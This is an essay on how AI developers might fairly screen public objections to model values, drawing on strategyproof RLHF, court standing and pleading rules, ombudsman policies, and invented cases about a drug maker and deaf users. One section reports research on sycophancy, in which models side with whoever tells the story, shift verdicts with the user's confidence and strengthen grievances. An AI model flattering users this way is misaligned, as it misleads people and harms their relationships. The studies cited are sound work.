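Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study whether RLHF can meet this standard. In their setting, *k* people with different preferences provide feedback, and any of them may answer strategically to pull the model's behaviour towards what they want. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that even one strategic person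 among the *k* can cause the model to serve the group badly.

They then show that any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do *k* times worse than the best possible model. An invented example partly shows why. Ten raters each have a favourite style of answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others. A compromise style is worth 0.9 to everybody, a total of 9. If the developer lets a randomly chosen rater pick the style, nobody gains by lying, but the total is only 1. To find the compromise, the developer has to ask people how much they value it, and a rater who hopes to get her own favourite has a reason to say she hates it.

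Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a pessimistic median algorithm that avoids most of this drawback. Medians resist exaggeration, so the median of the ten opinions about caution is 4 whether Leila says 6 or 10. "Pessimistic" means that the algorithm assumes the worst about answers on which it has little data, a common technique in machine learning. They prove that the method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that lying can bring only a small gain, and that it approaches the best possible model as the numbers of people and ratings grow. The proof assumes that the ratings cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough.

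A median has a drawback that matters more for complaints than for ordinary preferences. Suppose nine raters give 1 out of 10 to the importance of answers that work with screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, and a blind rater gives it 10. The average is 1.9, but the median is 1, as it would be if she had never taken part. Her rating has no effect for the same reason that Leila's exaggeration has none, because the median doesn't distinguish a heavy burden from an exaggerated one. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at what happens when she uses the model.

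The paper proves what raters could gain, but it doesn't show that they try to gain it. Someone paid to compare hundreds of answers may have no stake in any of them. The incentive to try is probably stronger in public consultations, where people take part because they care about the result.

### When a model hears only one side

OpenAI also used models to read and sort what participants wrote, so it matters how well models judge a complaint. Researchers have mostly studied this with the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote on each story, so researchers can compare a model's verdict with theirs.

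Studies usually find that models side with the storyteller too often. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested 11 models on such posts and on general requests for advice. Given each side of a conflict in turn, the models on average told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of cases. This is the consistency test with the narrator swapped. A model that clears both sides is responding mainly to who is speaking.

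The mistakes also varied with the gender of the partner mentioned in the post. When the community had blamed the poster, models were more likely than average to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The researchers think the models rely on assumptions about gender roles, which exaggerate a pattern already in the human verdicts.

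Later studies use similar measures. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) counts how often a model clears a poster whom the community blamed, and how often it clears both narrators in the same conflict. The second measure assumes that the model should give the two narrators opposite verdicts, which is too strict if each narrator leaves out a different fact. Ben could truthfully write that a new manager had nearly doubled his night shifts, and a fair reader who knew nothing about Ana might well take his side. The first measure avoids this problem because the model and the Reddit voters read the same account, although the voters haven't heard the other side either.

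*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 2,000 posts on which the community blamed the poster and 1,591 pairs of opposing accounts. It also reports that some models, before further training, gave almost the same verdict whatever the post said. A model that always answered "you were in the wrong" would never flatter anyone and would get a perfect score on both measures without assessing the quarrel.

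The same paper examines where the habit comes from. After SmolLM3, a small model, had learned from example answers, it offered emotional validation to 62 per cent of the posters whom the community had blamed. After further training on human preferences, the figure fell to 52 per cent, so preference training neither caused the habit in this model nor removed it. On general advice questions, the model accepted the user's framing slightly more often after preference training, with the rate rising from 91 to 95 per cent. Larger models may behave differently.

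The scoring instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separate validating someone's feelings from taking their side. If someone asks whether it would be wrong to cancel a trip, and the model says that her disappointment is understandable but she shouldn't cancel, the answer counts as a verdict against her. In the terms used for complaints, the model has acknowledged her grievance and rejected her claim. A study that counted every kind word as flattery would miss the rejection.

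*SWAY* (2026) tests how much a model's verdict changes with the user's wording. It varies how firmly the prompt commits to a position, and it includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the verdict changes while the story stays the same, confidence alone has influenced it, which would favour a practised complainant over someone like Wood. The models had to reply with a single label, which makes the results easy to compare but prevents answers such as "I would need to hear from your sister".

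Flattery also affects the person who receives it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. Some participants worked from four Reddit posts, on subjects such as household chores and relations with extended family, in which the top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o didn't. The researchers rewrote GPT-4o's replies to blame the poster in the same style, so that mainly the verdict differed. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those answers as better. A model can therefore strengthen a person's grievance before the complaint reaches anyone who could examine it.

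None of these studies tested a model reading objections to a company's rules. That task differs from advising a friend, and a developer could instruct the model to look for missing facts. But every objection submitted through a feedback form is one side's account, so the developer ought to check whether the findings apply.

### Sorting public comments with AI

American agencies face the same reading problem on a larger scale. In 2021 the federal Chief Data Officers Council reported on a trial of language software to help staff review public comments on proposed rules. Such software can group similar comments, label their themes and estimate whether each one supports or opposes the rule. Some Internal Revenue Service offices have also discussed using AI to read comments.

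The legal worry is that the software may misplace a comment that the agency has a duty to answer. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Counting supporters and opponents doesn't satisfy that duty, since one comment may contain the only significant objection.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments on a rule, software sorts them into 12 themes, and staff read 20 from each. A small firm points out that the rule conflicts with an older one, but the software puts the firm's letter among 800 about cost, so staff have a 1 in 40 chance of reading it. Sorting by stance can fail too. A wheelchair user who supports a rule on ramps but objects to its ten-year deadline may be counted as a supporter, and her objection goes unanswered.

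An unanswered objection can put a whole rule at risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts between states, because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. The dissenting justices doubted that any comment had clearly raised that concern. Because judges can disagree about whether an objection appears in the comments, an agency can't safely rely on a summary to find it.

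Software could help if staff used it to decide what to read first and then read every comment that raised a new point. It could also flag comments that fit no theme, since those are the most likely to contain unfamiliar objections. No law requires AI developers to answer objections to their published rules, so a user whose comment is overlooked cannot challenge the oversight in court.

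## Criteria an AI value-setting process could defend

Courts, ombudsmen and government agencies have screened complaints for far longer than AI developers have, and they publish their rules. A developer that wants defensible criteria might start with those rules, though each one excludes some people with valid complaints.

### Standing and personal stakes

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a personal stake in it. Lawyers call this requirement standing, but it has little to do with the moral standing to blame others, which a hypocrite may lose. Plaintiffs must show an injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court could probably remedy.

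In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the agency's decision to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The Supreme Court accepted that their objections were sincere but held unanimously that they could not sue, because none of the plaintiffs prescribed or took the drug and a general moral or policy objection is not an injury. Some of the doctors said that treating complications would take time from their other patients, but the Court found this link too speculative.

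The rule keeps judges out of arguments that belong to elected politicians. It also requires a personal stake, which people usually treat as a reason for suspicion. Ana could complain to a court about her night shifts, but Chloe, who has nothing to gain, generally could not do it for her. Sometimes nobody can sue, and the Court said that this was no reason to let the doctors do so. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), campaigners said that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered species. Their "special interest in the subject" did not give them standing, nor did a plan to return and see the animals at some unspecified time.

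People with money at stake seem to find it easier to get their complaints heard. Dewey (2025), in *Diamond Alternative Energy Summary*, reports that the Court voted 7 to 2 to let fuel producers challenge the federal approval of California's vehicle emissions standards. The standards applied to carmakers, but the fuel producers expected to sell less petrol. Sotomayor (2025), one of the two dissenting justices, thought the real dispute was about facts that the lower court should settle. The other, Jackson, said that the Court had refused to apply the same theory to "less powerful plaintiffs". She worried that the public sees the Court as favouring moneyed interests, but acknowledged that some researchers think its reputation for favouring business is unfounded. Even if those researchers are right, a company can put a figure on lost sales much more easily than a campaigner can on a lost species.

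A developer has less reason than a court to require complainants to have a personal stake. The Court could tell the doctors to take their objection to Congress or the regulator, but someone a developer turns away usually has nowhere else to object to its rules. The developer still needs to know who bears the burden of a rule, since the reasonable rejection test depends on it, but that person need not be the one who complains.

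### Plausibility

Until 2007, plaintiffs in American federal courts mostly had to give fair notice of what they were claiming. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) recounts how two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), replaced this standard with a test of plausibility. According to the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, which reprints part of the second decision, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether it is reasonable to infer from them that the defendant is liable. "Labels and conclusions" don't count as facts. FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary* adds that plaintiffs don't have to show at this stage that they are likely to win.

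This threshold spares defendants the expense of answering bare accusations, but it works badly when the defendant holds the evidence. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that senior officials had singled men out by race and religion. The majority reasoned that because Arab Muslim men had carried out the attacks, the detention of thousands of Arab Muslim men did not plausibly suggest deliberate discrimination. The best evidence of the officials' intent was in the government's files, which plaintiffs normally see only after passing this test. Commentators feared that many other claims would fail the same way.

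Judges also use their "judicial experience and common sense" to decide what is plausible. These are a poor guide to wrongs that few judges have experienced, and they probably would not have helped Carmita Wood in 1975.

Someone who objects to an AI system is in a position like Iqbal's, because she can't see the training data or other people's conversations. But a developer can check many claims far more easily than a court can, by giving the model a few hundred prompts and reading the answers. So the developer could set a very low threshold and consider any objection that describes something the model might have done or a rule in the developer's published document.

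### Persistent complainants and significant comments

Some people complain persistently to ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. The NSW Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant*, a manual for organisations in the Australian state of New South Wales, estimates that unreasonable conduct arises in about 3 to 5 per cent of cases but can take up 25 to 30 per cent of an organisation's resources. The estimate is based on feedback from organisations, which may recall their worst cases most easily.

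The manual lists many motives for such conduct, including revenge, loneliness and the pursuit of justice, but advises staff to respond to what a person does and writes instead of guessing the motive, so that bad behaviour doesn't count against a valid complaint. The NSW Ombudsman also warns against labels such as "vexatious", because they affect how other staff treat the person.

In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable actions by complainants* allows councils to restrict a persistent complainant to a single named officer, or to file letters without answering them. Staff must still read the letters in case one contains significant new information. The Ombudsman expects councils to give a warning first in most cases, give written reasons, explain how to complain about the restriction, and review it at least every 12 months. Peterborough City Council's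 *Unacceptable behaviour by complainants policy* also requires staff to judge each new complaint on its merits, even if it comes from someone on the council's register of persistent complainants. These rules limit how much staff time one person can take up, but they don't assume that the person is wrong.

Their weak point is the definition of unreasonable. Under the NSW Ombudsman's *Managing Unreasonable Conduct by Complainants policy* (2025), which governs the office's own staff, an argument can count as unreasonable if it is "incomprehensible" and takes up too much time. Giving little or no detail can count as a lack of cooperation. Wood gave no detail when she told an official that her reasons were personal. Managers must consider whether the case has merit and whether illiteracy, disability or a personal crisis explains the conduct, but only after an officer has reported the person. The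 English ombudsman has also let conduct override merit. Its policy (Commission for Local Administration in England, 2010) allowed staff to discontinue an investigation if the complainant kept breaking the restrictions.

American agencies, which have to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, screen comments by content instead. But the agency first decides which comments are significant, and a judge reviews that decision only if somebody can afford to sue. The duty to answer comments also doesn't settle how much weight agencies should give to their number, and the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) expressly takes no position on that.

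### A proposed procedure

A developer could combine the better parts of these rules in a procedure with seven stages:

1. Check whether an objection is authentic, and keep the answer separate from whether it is right.
2. Never reject an objection solely because of the objector's motive.
3. Help people restate an objection as a rule if they can't do it alone.
4. Count distinct reasons and ignore copies.
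5. Use the generalizability, consistency and reasonable rejection tests as questions that staff answer in writing. Failing one does not end the inquiry.
6. Publish the reasons for each rejection.
7. Hear appeals, and audit a sample of the objections that staff rejected.

This is only a proposal, and there is something to say against every stage.

The case for judging authenticity separately is that a forged letter can contain a good argument. The Administrative Conference of the United States accepts this, advising an agency that relies on a falsely attributed comment to post the comment without the name and mention it when publishing the final rule. Forgers still get a hearing this way, but the stolen name gains them nothing. The credibility of a report of experience depends more on who sent it, but developers can test many such reports directly. If someone writes that an assistant refused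 to help with a eulogy for a sex worker, staff can type in the same request. They need to verify the sender only when they can't reproduce what happened, as when a tenant says that her landlord's chatbot lost her repair request.

An objector's motive can be a reason to check facts that only the objector knows, so ignoring it would waste information. The second stage allows such checks and forbids only rejecting an objection on motive alone. It also leaves a developer exposed to firms that can afford to send a new objection every day. The New South Wales policy lets staff limit a difficult complainant to one issue a month. A developer could set a similar limit for every organisation from the start, without judging anybody's character.

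Helping people restate an objection takes time, and the helper may change what they meant. That risk is greater if the helper is the developer's own model, which might turn "it talks to me like I'm stupid" into a bland request for a friendlier tone. Staff could reduce the risk by keeping the original words next to the restated rule and asking the person to confirm or correct it. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman treats a refusal to specify the grounds of a complaint as unreasonable only if it comes "despite offers of help". A developer that offers no help can't fairly blame people for being vague.

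Ignoring duplicate letters gives campaigns no reason to send them, but it also hides how many people a rule burdens, which can matter. So staff could publish the number of letters that give each reason without using that number to judge whether the reason is good. If they need to know how many people a rule affects, they should survey a random sample of users. Software that groups letters by reason can misplace some, so a person should read any that it has trouble classifying.

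Using the tests as questions rather than gates makes decisions less predictable, because staff may weigh the answers differently on different days or find whatever answer suits the company. Gates would treat everybody alike, but they would have turned Wood away and admitted the nurse who works through flu. One way to limit discretion is to allow only two grounds for rejecting an objection as invalid, that its facts are wrong or that its principle does not hold up, and to make staff explain which applies. An objection that nobody can clarify would stay on file as unresolved.

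Publishing reasons would let objectors find out whether the developer disagreed with them or never read what they wrote. It would also give staff past decisions to be consistent with. The developer wouldn't have to answer every objection separately, because 1,000 objections may contain only 60 distinct reasons. But some answers would be dangerous to give in full. If a chemist objects that a model refuses harmless questions about toxins, explaining exactly which questions it refuses would help people get around the restriction. In that case the developer could publish the outcome and show the full reasons to an outside reviewer. It should also say when it accepts an objection but won't act on it yet because of the cost, so that nobody mistakes the delay for disagreement.

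Appeals correct some mistakes, but people who are confident and have time are the most likely to appeal. The New South Wales policy describes people who demand a review "simply because it is available" as a problem. It would be fair to require people who appeal to give a new fact or point to an argument that the published reasons don't address. An audit covers people who never appeal, because auditors choose which rejections to read. The people who made the original decisions shouldn't make that choice.

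### The drug maker and the deaf users

Two invented objections show how the stages work. In the first, a developer's AI assistant tells people who ask about a branded medicine that a generic version with the same active ingredient costs less. A law firm sends the developer a 12-page letter on behalf of a drug maker, saying that this endangers patients by steering them away from what their doctors prescribed.

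The letter is authentic, and the drug maker's motive is obvious. The branded drug costs $90 a month and the generic $12, so a patient who switches saves $936 a year, nearly all of which the drug maker loses. The second stage still requires staff to read on and ask what rule the company is proposing. The drug maker wants assistants to mention only the medicine that the doctor named.

The rule does badly when staff apply the three questions. The drug maker also sells generic copies of its rivals' drugs and advertises how cheap they are, so it seems unlikely to want the rule to apply to everyone. It doesn't mind the advertisements, and the only difference it can name between them and the chatbot is that a chatbot isn't a pharmacist, which is no reason to hide the price. Patients could also reasonably reject the rule, because whether some of them take the medicine at all depends on saving $936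 a year. The drug maker would object that it loses sales, but it has no claim to sales that depend on patients not knowing about an alternative.

However, the ninth page of the letter correctly states that some epilepsy drugs work only within a narrow range of doses, so switching between manufacturers can be risky. Britain's medicines regulator advises patients on certain epilepsy drugs, such as phenytoin, to stay with one manufacturer's product. Staff ask the assistant 50 questions about these drugs, and in 31 answers it recommends the cheapest version without mentioning the risk. So they reject the rule the drug maker wanted and accept a narrower one, that the assistant should tell patients on these drugs to speak to a pharmacist before switching. If staff had dismissed the letter because of the drug maker's motive, those patients would not have received this warning.

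The second objection comes from Maya, who has signed since childhood and writes English as a second language. Her whole message is, "Your AI think deaf is broken. Stop it." Thirty other deaf people sent similar messages after a discussion at their club.

Many courts and offices would have treated Maya's complaint worse than the drug maker's. The drug maker can show lost sales, as the fuel producers did, while Maya can report only an insult. Her message states a conclusion without any facts, so it would fail the plausibility test in *Iqbal*. A tired officer might also call it incomprehensible.

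In the third stage, someone asks Maya what happened, through a sign-language interpreter if she prefers. She had told the assistant that her newborn niece was deaf and asked how to prepare. It said it was sorry, listed hearing aids and surgery, and didn't mention sign language. Staff then try 200 similar questions. The assistant offers condolences in 120 answers and leaves out sign language in 150, which confirms the factual part of the complaint.

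Finding the principle takes longer. One of Maya's friends suggests that the assistant should never describe deafness as a loss. But a musician who goes deaf at 60 may well think of it as a loss, and he could reasonably reject a rule that makes the assistant correct him. Maya prefers a rule that the assistant shouldn't assume people are unhappy about a condition unless they say so, and should mention ways of living with it as well as ways of treating it. She could accept this for everyone, including the musician.

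Most deaf children have hearing parents, and these parents are the most likely to object. Some want to know about cochlear implants, which tend to work better when children get them early, so a rule that hid medical treatment could do a child great harm. Maya's rule hides nothing and only gives parents a few more sentences to read, while leaving out sign language could deprive a child of an early language. Some deaf people think that doctors push implants too hard, and they may want a stronger rule than Maya's. The staff should record that disagreement in the published reasons, because presenting Maya's rule as the view of all deaf people would be misleading.

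The 31 messages count as one reason because the senders had all discussed the matter at the same club. This does not weaken the complaint, which rests on the 200 answers and the comparison of burdens.

### Who bears the errors

Any filter that decides which objections staff examine in detail will make mistakes, and it matters who those mistakes harm. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 objections, of which 100 are valid, and its filter passes 80 valid objections and 90 invalid ones. Valid objections then make up 47 per cent of those that pass, up from 10 per cent of those received.

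Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The filter handles 80 valid and 810 invalid objections correctly, which makes it 89 per cent accurate, but a filter that rejected everything would be 90 per cent accurate. The 80 per cent pass rate for valid objections is more informative, but it can still hide differences between groups of writers. Suppose half of the valid objections come from less fluent writers, such as Maya, and the filter passes 60 per cent of theirs and all the other valid objections. Suppose also that less fluent writers sent 300 of the 1,000 objections and that the filter passes invalid objections from both groups at the same rate.

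| | Less fluent writers | Other writers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections sent | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Valid objections | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Valid objections that pass | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Valid objections that the filter rejects** | **20** | **0** | **20** |
| Invalid objections that pass | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total rejected | 245 | 585 | 830 |

All 20 lost objections come from the less fluent writers. The developer wouldn't notice, because it sees only the 170 objections that pass. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, because reasons are harder to find in unclear writing, and a filter that looks for them will miss some.

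An audit can find more of the missing objections if it targets the rejections most likely to include them. If auditors read 100 of the 830 rejections at random, they will find about 2.4 valid objections on average, and there is a 7 per cent chance that they will find none and wrongly conclude that the filter works. If they read 100 of the 245 rejections from less fluent writers, they can expect to find about 8. They can target these without knowing anything about the writers by starting with rejected messages that are very short, that mix languages, or that the filter marked as unclear.

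The developer can also test the filter before using it. Staff could take 50 valid objections from fluent writers, rewrite them in halting English without changing the content, and submit both versions. If the filter passes all 50 originals but only 30 of the rewritten versions, it is itself inconsistent.

Repairing the damage would be feasible in this example. Spending half an hour with the writer of each of the 245 rejected messages would take about 120 hours, or about six hours per valid objection if that recovered all 20. In practice it would recover fewer, and it would also make some invalid objections sound better. But staff can still reject an invalid objection later, after wasting some hours on it, whereas people go on living with a bad rule when the filter rejects a valid one.

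### Other ways to decide

A developer could avoid judging merit by asking a large sample of people what they want and adopting the most popular answers, much as the surveys described earlier do. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whose principle is sound, so neither the developer nor a panel of philosophers can pass off its own opinions as neutral judgment. For matters of taste, such as answer length or emoji use, there is usually no wrong to look for, so a popular default is the obvious choice.

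Pooling would probably get the drug maker's main demand right too, because most people want to hear about cheaper medicine. It would handle the epilepsy warning and Maya's case badly. If 4 in every 1,000 adults grew up signing, a survey of 1,000 people would include about four of them. The other 996 may never have thought about how an assistant talks about deafness, but their answers would outweigh those of the four who have. A larger sample would have the same proportions.

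A citizens' panel of people chosen by lot has more time to think. Its members could hear from Maya, the musician and a surgeon before making up their minds, and none of them would lose money whatever they decided. But a panel can take only a few questions, so somebody must choose them. On the same assumption, a panel of 150 would have only a 45 per cent chance of including anyone who grew up signing, so the organisers would have to invite some as witnesses. Those who set up a panel can also ignore it. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

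A board of experts would be faster and more consistent, and it would be the best judge of the epilepsy question. On deafness, its advantage would depend on its members. A board of hearing doctors might consider the assistant's condolences polite. Experts in ethics are good at examining a principle once somebody has stated it, but the process also needs people who can state it in the first place.

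Experts could check medical or technical facts, and a panel could take the few disputes in which reasonable people weigh the burdens differently, such as that of the café owner whose ramp would cost half a year's income. Somebody would still have to handle the other 990 objections, and in most proposals that would be the developer.

### The developer as judge

A developer has a stake in almost every objection it hears. Changing a model costs money, and some changes lose customers. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, so a company might be slow to accept an objection to flattery. If the drug maker in the example spent $5 million a year on the developer's services, the staff reading its letter would have a reason to be generous. The staff might also share political or religious opinions that make some objections sound sillier than they are.

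A developer's stake in a decision doesn't show that the decision is wrong, any more than anyone else's motives would. But its reasons often rest on facts that only it knows, so outsiders can't easily check its claim that a change would make a model less safe or take six months. The developer's stake is therefore a reason for somebody else to look at its evidence, just as the drug maker's stake was a reason to test the claim about epilepsy.

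Public bodies have the same problem in their complaints offices. The New South Wales manual tells staff that they effectively "own" a complaint and decide whether to deal with it, and the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman describes an "inherent imbalance of power" between organisations and individuals. The usual remedy is a second review by someone outside the organisation. For example, if Peterborough's council renews a resident's restriction, the resident can go to the ombudsman.

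AI developers could set up something similar. Meta created an Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about individual posts. Meta funds it through a trust and has agreed to follow its rulings on those posts, but treats its policy recommendations as advice. A board like this would be better than no outside judge, though most objections to an AI system's values are about policy, where Meta's board has the least power. Several developers could jointly fund one ombudsman so that no single company could end the funding, but that ombudsman might still be reluctant to accept objections that would cost all of its funders money.

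A government regulator doesn't depend on the companies in that way and could compel them to answer. But governments have their own stake in what an assistant says about them. A minister who dislikes its answers on corruption could present a personal complaint as a public one, so someone outside the government would need to review the regulator's rulings on political content. Courts are more independent, but they would bring back the rules on standing that kept out the wildlife campaigners. Leaving complaints to the market would help people who can switch assistants, but not a tenant whose landlord chose the chatbot.

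The outside judge could do the parts of the work where the developer's interest matters most. The developer's staff would still run the first five stages, because they have the model and the records, and would publish reasons. An ombudsman would hear appeals, choose which rejections to audit, and see the evidence that the developer doesn't publish. The developer should not choose the audit sample, since it could leave out the rejections it least wants read.

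A reasonable argument against letting the ombudsman change the model's rules directly is that the developer would be responsible for a dangerous change it hadn't chosen. The ombudsman could instead find an objection valid and give the developer 60 days to act or explain publicly why it won't. Nearly all English councils follow their ombudsman's recommendations, even though they have no legal duty to. But councils also have opposition parties and a local press that notice when they refuse, and an AI company might find it easier to ignore a report about 31 people from a deaf club. The developer would probably need a legal duty to reply to objections from small groups like Maya's.
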